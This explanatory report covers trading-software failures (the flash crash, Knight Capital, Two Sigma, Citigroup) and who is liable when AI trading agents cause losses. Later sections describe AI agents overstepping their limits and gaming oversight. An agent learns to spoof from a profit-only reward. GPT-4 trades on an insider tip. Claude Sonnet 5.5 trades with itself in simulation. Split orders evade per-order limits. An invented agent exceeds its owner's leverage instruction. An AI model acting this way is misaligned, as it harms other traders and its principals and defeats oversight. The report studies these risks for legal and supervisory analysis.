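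The full findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates to 30 September, now put the sell program at the centre of the explanation. The firm had wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In another large sale within the previous year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

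A target based on volume is common, and it seems cautious, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands six times within that minute because its buyers quickly resell it. The program then speeds up in response to volume that its own sales have created:

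| Minute | Program sells | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 19,891 |
| Eventually | 1,957 | 21,739 |

In general, if other traders exchange *B* contracts a minute, the program's target is a share *p* of the volume, and each contract it sells changes hands *n* times, its sales approach

*s* = *pB* / (1 − *pn*)

per minute. With no reselling (*n* = 1), that is 989 contracts. At *n* = 6 it is almost twice as many, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. If *n* exceeded about 11, sales would grow without limit until the program had nothing left to sell.

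The regulators' staff similarly found from the records that in the 14 seconds before the low, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Buy orders in the E-mini order book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market and driven away many buyers, and the staff attributed the crash to the combination of these conditions and the selling program.

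The program worked under the narrow definition of correct code. It had valid access, its owner had a legitimate reason to sell, and it followed its volume target. But its settings included no instruction to slow down if the price collapsed.

### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the program's importance the day after the report came out. The program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the firm accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group also pointed out that other traders could not see the total size of the sale.

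These figures fit the regulators' findings. Their staff found that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves 40,000, or 53% of the total, for the recovery. The share of under 5% is also unsurprising for a program that aims at 9% of the previous minute's volume, because if volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old figure is 4.5% of the new one.

But the program's share of volume is a poor measure of its influence when much of that volume consists of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A seller who permanently disposes of 1,000 contracts puts more pressure on the price than two traders who sell each other 1,000 contracts and end where they started. The high-frequency traders made 27,000 trades but added only 200 contracts to their holdings. CME Group's objection is stronger as a warning against attributing the fall to the program alone. The firm kept selling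 while prices recovered, so its sales were not enough by themselves to keep the market falling.

Nobody penalised the seller. Using a program with no price limit was legal, and CME Group said the orders and the way the firm placed them were consistent with market practice.

### How researchers revised the account

In a June 2010 survey cited in the slide presentation *The Flash Crash*, over 80% of American retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary cause of the volatility on 6 May. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this belief with the exchange's audit trail, which identifies the account behind each trade. They compared 6 May with the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell. The presentation concludes that these traders did not cause the crash. In its account,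 prices fell because long-term sellers briefly wanted to sell much more than long-term buyers wanted to buy, and other traders would hold the surplus only at a much lower price.

According to that finding, high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but they may still have done harm. If they passed contracts to each other every day, as the slides suggest, the practice could have had a much larger effect on a day when a large program was reacting to volume.

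Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) looks at links between markets instead. Traders known as arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which lets buyers in one market absorb sales in another. Menkveld and Yueshen had data from Waddell & Reed itself and found what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, which would have left a large seller in one market with only the buyers already there. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they report that prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and that the shares in which this first happened were the first to crash. Their explanation is compatible with the regulators' account and adds a reason why the sale did so much damage.

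### A new suspect five years later

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London. The regulators' report had not mentioned him. The law firm Hagens Berman says the case began with a whistleblower it represented.

CFTC (2015) alleges that Sarao modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once, at neighbouring prices. The program kept moving these orders to keep them at least three or four price levels above the lowest offer. Other traders could see the orders, but the orders were unlikely to be filled, and Sarao eventually cancelled the vast majority. He allegedly did this on more than 400 trading days. On 6 May 2010, the program ran for over two hours before the market fell steeply, with close to $200 million of sell orders. The CFTC alleges that the program contributed to the conditions behind the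 crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this allegation using every change to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond. Earlier studies had mostly used completed trades, which leave out cancelled orders. Aldrich's team found a growing surplus of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, as Sarao's tactics would produce. But across a variety of days, surpluses at those distant levels had little or no relationship with later prices, and any effect was tiny. This result is compatible with the spoofing experiments by Cartea and colleagues, who measured orders at the best price, where other traders have more reason to react.

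Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They also argue that even if it would not have happened without him, he couldn't have foreseen it. The regulators' original explanation fits their data better, and in their simulation a large sale under similar conditions produces a crash. However, they acknowledge that their evidence can't completely rule out Sarao's orders as a cause. A trading program could have been searching for sell orders far from the market price and stopped trading when it found them, and no outsider has the code of every program active that day.

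The same researchers also re-examined what ended the crash. Public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had become increasingly late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The five-second pause came at almost the same time. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could now tell which prices were old, or both. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because heavy trading could have caused the delays.

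In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC 2016). A civil settlement required him to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and give up $12.9 million in profits, and it banned him from trading for life (CFTC 2016, second release). Neither required a judge to decide whether he had caused the flash crash, and a person can be guilty of spoofing on the day of a crash without having caused it.

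The sell program therefore remains the best-supported trigger, in a market that was already short of buyers. Sarao may have made the crash slightly worse. Investigators can't rerun 6 May without the sell program or without Sarao, so the remaining dispute depends on models of how other traders would have behaved.

### Knight Capital: old code on one server

The cause of Knight Capital's losses is much clearer, because nearly everything that mattered happened inside one firm, a large American broker. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 to a decision made nine years earlier.

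Knight's order router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003, the router used a function called Power Peg, and the code stayed on the servers after Knight stopped using it. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop the router once a customer's order was complete, such as after ten trades of 100 shares for an order of 1,000. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

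In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

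From 8:01 on the morning of the launch until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 45 minutes, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others short. It eventually lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

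Several controls could have limited the damage:

- Another part of Knight's system knew that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but going over it didn't block new orders. Knight's positions reached a total of about $6.65 billion.
- The main risk screen showed positions but not their limits, and gave no automatic alerts. Under heavy trading it also fell behind.
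- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but couldn't tell where they came from. Technicians then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Disconnecting the router first would have given them time to diagnose the fault safely.

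The SEC held Knight responsible for inadequate controls rather than for the coding mistake itself. Knight paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case under a rule on brokers' access to exchanges (SEC, 2013). The losses were far larger than the fine and pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

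Knight could have found these gaps after an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check whether its other systems could also send large numbers of mistaken orders. A firm could repeat this mistake with a trading agent if it fixed only the latest failure, for instance by deleting one harmful note from the agent's memory but leaving its order limits unchanged.

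### Two Sigma: authorised access, unauthorised changes

In January 2025, the SEC settled a case against two affiliated investment firms, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers. The firms used computer models to forecast prices and help decide what clients' funds bought and sold. According to the SEC's order, an employee changed the parameters of more than a dozen models without approval, and the firms made investments for clients that they would not otherwise have made. The SEC did not report a break-in or a coding fault like Knight's.

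A parameter is a number that the code reads when it runs, so changing one can alter the trades without altering the program. Suppose a model combines two forecasts for a share, +4% and −2%, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that the firm has approved. The combined forecast is +2.8%, and the model buys. If someone swaps the weights, the forecast becomes −0.8%, and the model sells. Testing the code would reveal no fault in either case.

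The SEC found that staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but that the firms did not address it until August 2023. It also found that the firms lacked adequate written procedures and had failed to supervise the employee. Each firm paid a $45 million penalty, and together they repaid affected clients $165 million. Like Knight, they settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The employee had genuine access to edit the parameters, but having access didn't mean that anyone had reviewed a particular edit. A stronger system would have required a second person to approve each change before it affected real trades. The same applies to changes to a language-model agent's instructions or leverage setting. A person who can edit the standing instructions of thousands of agents can change how all of them trade without placing an order.

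Comparing the models with their approved versions would also have revealed the changes sooner than watching profits. The changes helped some clients and hurt others, so the firm's overall results could have looked healthy while some accounts lost money.

In September 2025, prosecutors charged a former employee named Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the indictment alleges that after Two Sigma discovered the scheme, Wu changed the parameters again to hide what he had done. If so, his access also let him tamper with evidence, so investigators would need a change history that he couldn't edit. The SEC's order establishes what the firms failed to do, but Wu's intent is a matter for the criminal case.

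The order also penalised the firms for agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with a government agency. Such a requirement can deprive regulators of useful information. Sarao's case, for example, began with an outsider's tip, years after the official investigation had closed.

### Comparing the cases

At Citigroup, controls blocked only part of a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares made a typing error and created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the British conduct regulator, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion but let the other $189 billion, over 3,000 times the intended order, through to a trading algorithm, which began to sell it in portions. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, as FIN (2024) reports.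 The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further fine of £33.9 million, in that regulator's first action under its algorithmic-trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

| Case | Time to findings | Technical cause | Failed or missing control | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Nearly 5 months | Sales tied to volume in a thin market (disputed) | No price or time limit in the sell program | None for the seller; $38.6 million and a trading ban for Sarao's spoofing |
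| Knight, 2012 | 14 months | Old code on one server | No second check of the installation and no automatic capital limit | $12 million |
| Two Sigma, 2025 order | 17 months after the firms addressed the weakness | Unauthorised parameter changes | No effective approval of changes | $90 million, plus $165 million repaid |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 2 years | Typing error passed to an algorithm | Order limits that blocked only part of the error | £61.6 million |

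The quickest findings are also the most disputed. At Knight, investigators could tell directly from the code and server records why the router kept sending orders. The flash-crash investigators knew within weeks who had traded and when, but they also had to judge how hundreds of other traders would have acted without the sell program. A crash involving many language-model agents would probably lead to the same kind of dispute, even if every firm kept perfect records.

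The penalties were not proportional to the losses. Knight's penalty was about 3% of what it lost, while Two Sigma's was more than half of what it repaid. Two Sigma's failure hurt clients, and its staff had known about the weakness for years, whereas Knight lost mostly its own money. These differences probably affected the penalties more than whether the code was faulty.

### No completed inquiry into an AI trading agent

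As of early December 2026, there is no known completed official inquiry into a loss or market disruption caused by a reinforcement-learning or language-model trading agent. Two Sigma is well known for using machine learning, but the SEC's case against it concerned changes a person made to its models, not behaviour the models had learned.

The lack of an inquiry is only weak evidence that these agents are safe. The retail products are only months old, and the SEC took 14 months to publish its findings on Knight, even though the failure was obvious within minutes and the firm had the code. If a retail agent had failed badly in its first week, the findings might still be months away. A less visible failure could take much longer to be discovered, as Sarao's spoofing did.

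## Who is responsible under law and contract

Regulators penalised Sarao for orders he intended to cancel, but they penalised Knight, Two Sigma and Citigroup for weak controls. A harmful trade by an agent can raise both issues, and two more about money:

- Who broke a market rule, such as the ban on spoofing?
- Who failed to supervise or control the agent?
- Who must compensate the people who lost money?
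- If nobody has to, who bears the loss under the contracts?

The answers often differ. A broker might pay a regulator a fine for missing controls while its customer still bears the trading loss.

The agent itself can't be held responsible, because software has no legal personality and no money of its own. Responsibility can fall on the customer, a firm that uses the agent to trade, the broker that passes on its orders, the developer that built it, or the supplier of the underlying model. One company can have several of these roles. When a customer connects an outside agent to Robinhood, Robinhood is only the broker, but it also supplies the agents inside its own app.

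### What US law requires for spoofing and manipulation

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are, from innocent accident through negligence and recklessness to intent. US law on disruptive futures trading, which FindLaw reproduces, bans three practices. *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the regulator, the CFTC, requires a different state of mind for each.

| Banned practice | State of mind required |
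|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest bid | None |
| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period | At least recklessness |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before execution |

An agent can't commit the offence in the top row on an exchange that automatically matches orders at the best price. The closing period matters because exchanges use it to set the prices that determine payments under futures contracts. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing.

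To prove spoofing, the CFTC must show that the trader placed an order intending to cancel it, but not that they wanted to mislead anyone. A single order can be enough, and a partial fill is not automatically a defence. Cancelling an order placed in good faith is lawful, so investigators look at the trader's pattern of orders, how often they were filled and what the market was doing at the time.

The SEC has no separate spoofing statute for shares, so it relies on general bans on manipulation and fraud. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act covers trading that moves a price and is meant to induce others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) covers deceptive schemes, and courts generally accept some form of recklessness as the required state of mind. But *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, states that every American spoofing case requires proof that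 the person intended to cancel the orders.

When a person designs the strategy, the program can supply that proof. In 2015, futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the spoofing ban. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would "pump" the market. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (Scopino, 2016) notes that in the CFTC's early cases against high-speed trading firms, the evidence apparently showed that people had directed the misconduct.

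### When nobody told the agent to manipulate

Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof from a reward that contained only profit and costs. If a firm deployed a similar agent, the agent's orders might show the same fill rates as Coscia's, but no programmer could testify that anyone had asked for that pattern. The firm would have intended to make a profit, which is lawful, and nobody there would have intended to cancel any particular order.

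The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises the legal scholar Lin's argument that securities law was designed for people with recognisable bad intentions and is hard to apply to opaque programs that act without a guilty mind. Ropes & Gray (2026), whose lawyers handle enforcement cases, also describe intent as a key challenge for regulators when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. If this is right, a firm could benefit from not examining its agent too closely, because intent is harder to prove when its staff know less.

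In laws against spoofing, intent means a person's intent. A court could try to treat an agent's behaviour as intent if the agent's policy almost always cancels its large orders, on the grounds that this is equivalent to intending to cancel them. However, no American court is known to have found a firm liable for spoofing on this basis.

One good reply to this argument is that firms rarely stay ignorant for long, because exchanges and brokers monitor orders. Once a firm has received a clear warning that its agent places large orders and cancels them, staff who leave it running know what it will do next. A prosecutor could reasonably call that intent, although a defence lawyer would say that knowing about a risk is only recklessness, which is not enough for spoofing.

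Recklessness is enough for some other offences, however. Since 2011, a CFTC rule has banned reckless as well as intentional deceptive schemes. A firm that trained an agent purely on profit, gave it unlimited orders and cancellations, and never checked for manipulation would have trouble presenting this as ordinary care, especially now that published experiments have shown the risk. But the standard is demanding, and a firm may know that some agents learn to spoof without knowing that its own agent probably will.

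Scopino also examines claims under the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, which requires firms registered with the agency to supervise the handling of trading accounts diligently. The regulator has to show that the firm failed to do this, but doesn't have to prove intent. For brokers and registered fund managers, this probably closes most of the gap left by the need to prove intent elsewhere, but a private trader who uses an agent for their own account usually isn't registered and has no such duty.

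### EU rules based on effect

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation partly by its effect. Under Article 12, manipulation includes any trade or order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that fixes a price at an artificial level. The article mentions orders and cancellations by algorithms. It provides a defence for someone who had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the national regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted few such practices.

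An agent that learned to spoof could therefore fall within the EU ban from its first misleading order, even if nobody at the firm knew. It is less clear whether the ban covers the round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied. The round trip profits from moving the price, but every order in it is genuine and trades, so a regulator would have to show that the resulting price was artificial. Spreading false statements, such as the social media posts in Byrd's later experiment, is covered if the person who spread them knew, or ought to have known, that they were false, which is a standard closer to negligence.

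*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* nevertheless urges the EU to replace its assessment of state of mind with a test of harm to the market. This seems to understate how far Article 12 already goes in that direction. But purpose still matters in practice, because a firm will defend its orders by explaining why it placed them. The EU's separate directive on criminal penalties also requires intent for serious manipulation. A firm that manipulates a market unwittingly may therefore face a civil fine in the EU, but its managers are unlikely to go to prison.

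The table applies these rules to a firm whose agent learned to spoof without instruction. Courts have not tested these answers.

| What the firm did | US spoofing ban | US ban on reckless deception | US supervision duty, if registered | EU civil ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for manipulation and received no warning | Probably not broken | Probably not broken | Probably met | Broken if the orders gave a misleading signal |
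| Never tested for manipulation | Probably not broken | Arguable | Probably broken | The same |
| Left the agent running after clear warnings | Probably broken | Probably broken | Almost certainly broken | The same |

Both American and EU law are harder to apply to learned collusion. American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade. EU competition law also covers "concerted practices", but these still require some contact or coordination between firms. Agents that independently learn to trade less aggressively have made no agreement, so their owners may not have broken any rule, even if other traders lose money as a result.

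Insider trading raises a different problem, because a company can have inside information that its trader doesn't. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, the company has a defence if it shows that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and that it had reasonable policies to prevent misuse. WhiteStone, the fictional company where GPT-4 traded on a tip, would probably struggle to use this defence, because no individual made the decision and GPT-4 had received the tip. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a student note from Georgetown's law school, argues that existing legal obligations are not enough to protect firms from liability for such trades, and that no statute yet deals specifically with insider trading by AI.

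### Duties to control the agent

Some duties apply before anyone has done anything wrong. The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges and similar venues to have automatic controls. These must block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with obviously wrong prices or sizes, and orders for securities the customer may not trade. The thresholds must cover a customer's combined orders, so splitting a large order shouldn't get around them. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

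The rule would apply to an order from a language model the same way it applies to one typed by a person. But it covers only what a broker can check when the order is placed. A purchase within the customer's credit limit passes, even if it contradicts what the customer told the agent.

EU Regulation 2017/589 goes further into how the agent works. It applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, which EU law defines broadly enough to include language-model agents that decide on orders with little or no human involvement. These firms must:

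- test the algorithm before using it, including whether it behaves in unintended ways or contributes to disorderly trading
- deploy it cautiously, with preset limits on matters such as the number and value of its orders
- have a senior manager's delegate approve each deployment and substantial update
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem
- run automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation
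- be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once on every exchange, which the regulation calls kill functionality
- review and validate their systems every year.

A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements and can't transfer that responsibility to the developer by contract. The requirement to test for unintended behaviour is especially relevant to an agent trained only on profit. If the firm tested the agent in a simulator where other traders never react to its orders, the tests could not have detected manipulation, and a regulator could fault them without considering anyone's intent.

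It is less clear how the approval requirement applies to language models. A new sentence in a prompt can change an agent's trades more than a new version of its code, so a firm would be wise to treat important prompt changes as substantial updates. The supplier might also change the model without telling the firm. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) see a similar problem in the rules banks follow for managing models, which assume stable systems and rely on validating them once. They propose continuous checks at several levels, from software beside each model to monitoring agents run by regulators.

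A lack of alerts doesn't prove that a firm supervised an agent well. In simulated market making by Nandi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions with only its task instructions and no checks on its orders. Software that rejected such orders reduced this to zero, but only because it made the alert impossible. The software and other order limits together also reduced the amount Sonnet bought and sold by about 15%.

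The same study shows that a limit on individual orders can easily miss a pattern across them. Such a limit could reject one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots at the same price. A software search for schedules of split orders found some that evaded all the conduct rules. A detector trained on trading data caught all 2,400 tested schedules, but it also flagged 15% of sessions by a legitimate large market maker. Reasonable supervision therefore involves a trade-off between missed manipulation and false alarms, and a firm should record why it chose the balance it did.

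### Records and named managers

EU firms must keep data on their orders and trades for five years, and each order record must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. American brokers must keep records of customers' orders for at least three years. But these rules were written for orders and don't clearly require a firm to keep an agent's full prompts, stored memory or tool calls. A firm could therefore have a complete five-year record of its agent's trades even if its model supplier had deleted the text that explained them.

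In the UK, a regulator can also hold an individual manager responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has written responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager if it shows that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Firms must also certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms, or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the rules, are fit for the job.

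A manager can be held responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions, even without knowing that the agent would spoof. This avoids much of the problem of intent. But the standard also protects a manager whose agent misbehaved despite serious testing, and the regulator has to prove its case.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract

Parties also make contracts through their programs, and a court may have to decide whether one party knew the other had made a mistake. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

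Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker that traded there with its own software. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine stopped the program that supplied most of the prices on its platform. The order book became very thin, and some leveraged customers no longer appeared to have enough margin. The platform automatically liquidated their positions by buying ether at the best price available.

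B2C2 offered the best price. Its programmer had set the software to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each if it couldn't get enough market data, as a precaution against trading at a bad price. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The program sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the usual price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said filled orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

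Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay such a price. But neither side's staff knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because the programs were deterministic, meaning they always did what their programmers had set them to do. The majority asked whether he had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, that such a price could only result from a mistake, and had tried to exploit it. It found that he had not, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

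One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. His approach would be easier to apply to a trading agent that learns, because it doesn't require finding the person who chose the price.

The majority's approach works well for a fixed rule, such as buying $100 of a stock after every 2% fall. It works less well for a language model, which can choose a price that no programmer or customer considered. A court might look to the developer, the person who wrote the instruction, or the person who left the agent running, and each may know different things. The trial judge expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

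The decision concerned mistakes in contracts, not market manipulation, and it doesn't bind courts in other countries. But the court considered what the programmer knew up to the moment of the trade, which is similar to the American argument about warnings. Someone who learns that an agent is exploiting an error and leaves it running is in a much weaker position than someone who never knew.

### Who bears a retail customer's loss

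Most losses by retail agents will involve no manipulation, and the contract usually determines who bears them. Finder compared the platforms' published terms and found that all placed the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Platform | What its terms say | Protection for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for an agent's trades, and Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit connected agents | A separate account, a notification of each trade, and the ability to disconnect the agent |
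| Public | The customer alone decides whether a strategy is suitable and must check the instructions | Approval of each agent before it starts |
| SoFi's Composer | The customer makes the final decision on every trade, and departs from the generated strategy at their own risk | – |

Robinhood's support staff can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. This could help a customer prove that an agent ignored a clear instruction, but under these terms Robinhood still wouldn't have to pay.

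Section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act limits these terms by voiding any that waive compliance with the Act, so a broker can't use a disclaimer to escape the Market Access Rule. But it can use one to argue that it never took on a wider duty. Under Regulation Best Interest, an American broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or strategy. If the customer's own copy of Claude chooses the trade, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. That argument is weaker when the broker supplies the agent, chooses its model and presents its suggestions in the broker's own app.

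The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't cover falls in value or claims about bad advice, as Finder notes, though customers sometimes expect insurance to cover an agent's losses. SIPC protects customers of American brokerages when a brokerage fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 each, including at most $250,000 in cash. If an agent buys a stock for $10,000 and it falls to $4,000, nothing is missing, because the customer still owns the stock. SIPC doesn't ordinarily cover futures either.

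### The developer and the model supplier

A customer could try to recover trading losses from the agent's developer. If the developer promised that the agent would never exceed a leverage limit and it did, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract or misrepresentation, though software contracts commonly cap what the developer has to pay. Without a specific promise, the claim is much harder, because American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from the maker of a defective product. New EU rules that treat software as a product apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not trading losses.

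A developer who knowingly helps with manipulation can also share responsibility for it, though this is difficult to prove. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. In 2019, a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. The supplier of a general-purpose model is even further removed from the manipulation, since it may not know that a customer is using the model to trade.

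A developer would have more duties if the law treated it as an investment adviser, because advisers must act in their clients' interests. One of the main questions American lawmakers have asked is whether a company counts as an adviser if its agent picks stocks for the public.

### What regulators had decided by December 2026

In June 2026, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. Several concern who is responsible. They ask:

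- whether using an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including supervision, record-keeping and acting in the customer's best interest
- what liability developers have when their agents trade for retail investors
- when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or an investment adviser
- whether the SEC has required limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or logs and a process for disputes
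- whether the SEC has enough legal authority, or Congress needs to act.

The others cover matters such as consultation with the platforms, customers' data, herding and false information. The letter also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in software that guides investors.

The personal blog elmerdata.ai found no public answer by 13 August, and none appears to have followed by early December. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already indicated his general approach in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), where he praised the SEC's decision in the 1990s to let electronic trading systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the heavier ones for exchanges. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he rejected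 the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said firms should expect scrutiny of how they govern and explain their models. He also listed possible new rules on when trading software counts as a broker. Such rules could eventually answer part of the letter, but a customer today can't tell from his list who is liable for an agent's mistake.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, applies its existing supervision rules to AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and be hard to audit. It also said that badly designed rewards could harm investors or markets.

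European regulators have taken a similar position. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in 2024 that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In the UK, the FCA has said that it will rely on existing rules, including those on senior managers, and doesn't plan separate ones for AI.

The Bank of England has expressed more doubt about whether existing rules are enough. In her June speech, Breeden said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. She suggested new accountability frameworks may be needed, and the Bank and the FCA are discussing the issue with a group of experts from finance, technology and universities. She also cited a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, opened on 10 June by the Financial Stability Board (FSB),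 a group of financial authorities from major economies. The FSB's recommendations don't bind firms unless national authorities adopt them.

### Applying the rules to the example agent

In the invented case, the owner told the agent never to use more than 2 times leverage, but nobody added that limit to the order software. The agent bought $50,000 of an asset with $10,000, and the account lost about $5,600.

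If the owner is a private individual trading their own money, probably nobody broke a market rule. Borrowing heavily to buy an asset after good news is lawful and misleads no one. The owner had no legal duty to supervise the agent. The broker had to enforce its own margin limits, and the order was within them. The Market Access Rule wouldn't ordinarily apply, because the agent traded perpetual futures, not shares.

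The owner's best claim is against the developer, and it depends on what the developer promised. If the developer advertised that the agent would obey limits written in plain English, the owner could claim the part of the loss caused by exceeding the limit. At 2 times leverage, the account would have lost $2,222 by the same day instead of $5,556, so the claim would be for about $3,330. If the developer had warned that written instructions might fail and that customers should set a hard limit, the owner would probably bear the whole loss.

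Responsibility is different if an investment firm ran the agent for a client. An American adviser must act in its clients' interests and have written procedures to prevent violations, so it would have trouble explaining why a limit agreed with the client existed only in a prompt. In the EU, a regulator could also ask who approved the agent and whether the firm had tested what happened when the agent tried to exceed the limit. The client would also have a claim against the firm, and the firm might try to recover what it pays from the developer.

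Suppose the private owner's agent learned to spoof instead, and made $600 at other traders' expense. The exchange warned the owner about the agent's cancelled orders on day 10, but the owner left it running until day 29. On an American futures exchange, the CFTC would have a reasonable case over the orders placed after day 10, but probably not over the earlier ones, because the owner hadn't known about them and had no duty to supervise. The American spoofing ban covers only exchanges and other venues registered with the CFTC, so it might not apply if the agent traded on an offshore crypto exchange. On an EU exchange, the civil ban also applies to private individuals, and a regulator could include the misleading orders placed before the warning in its case.
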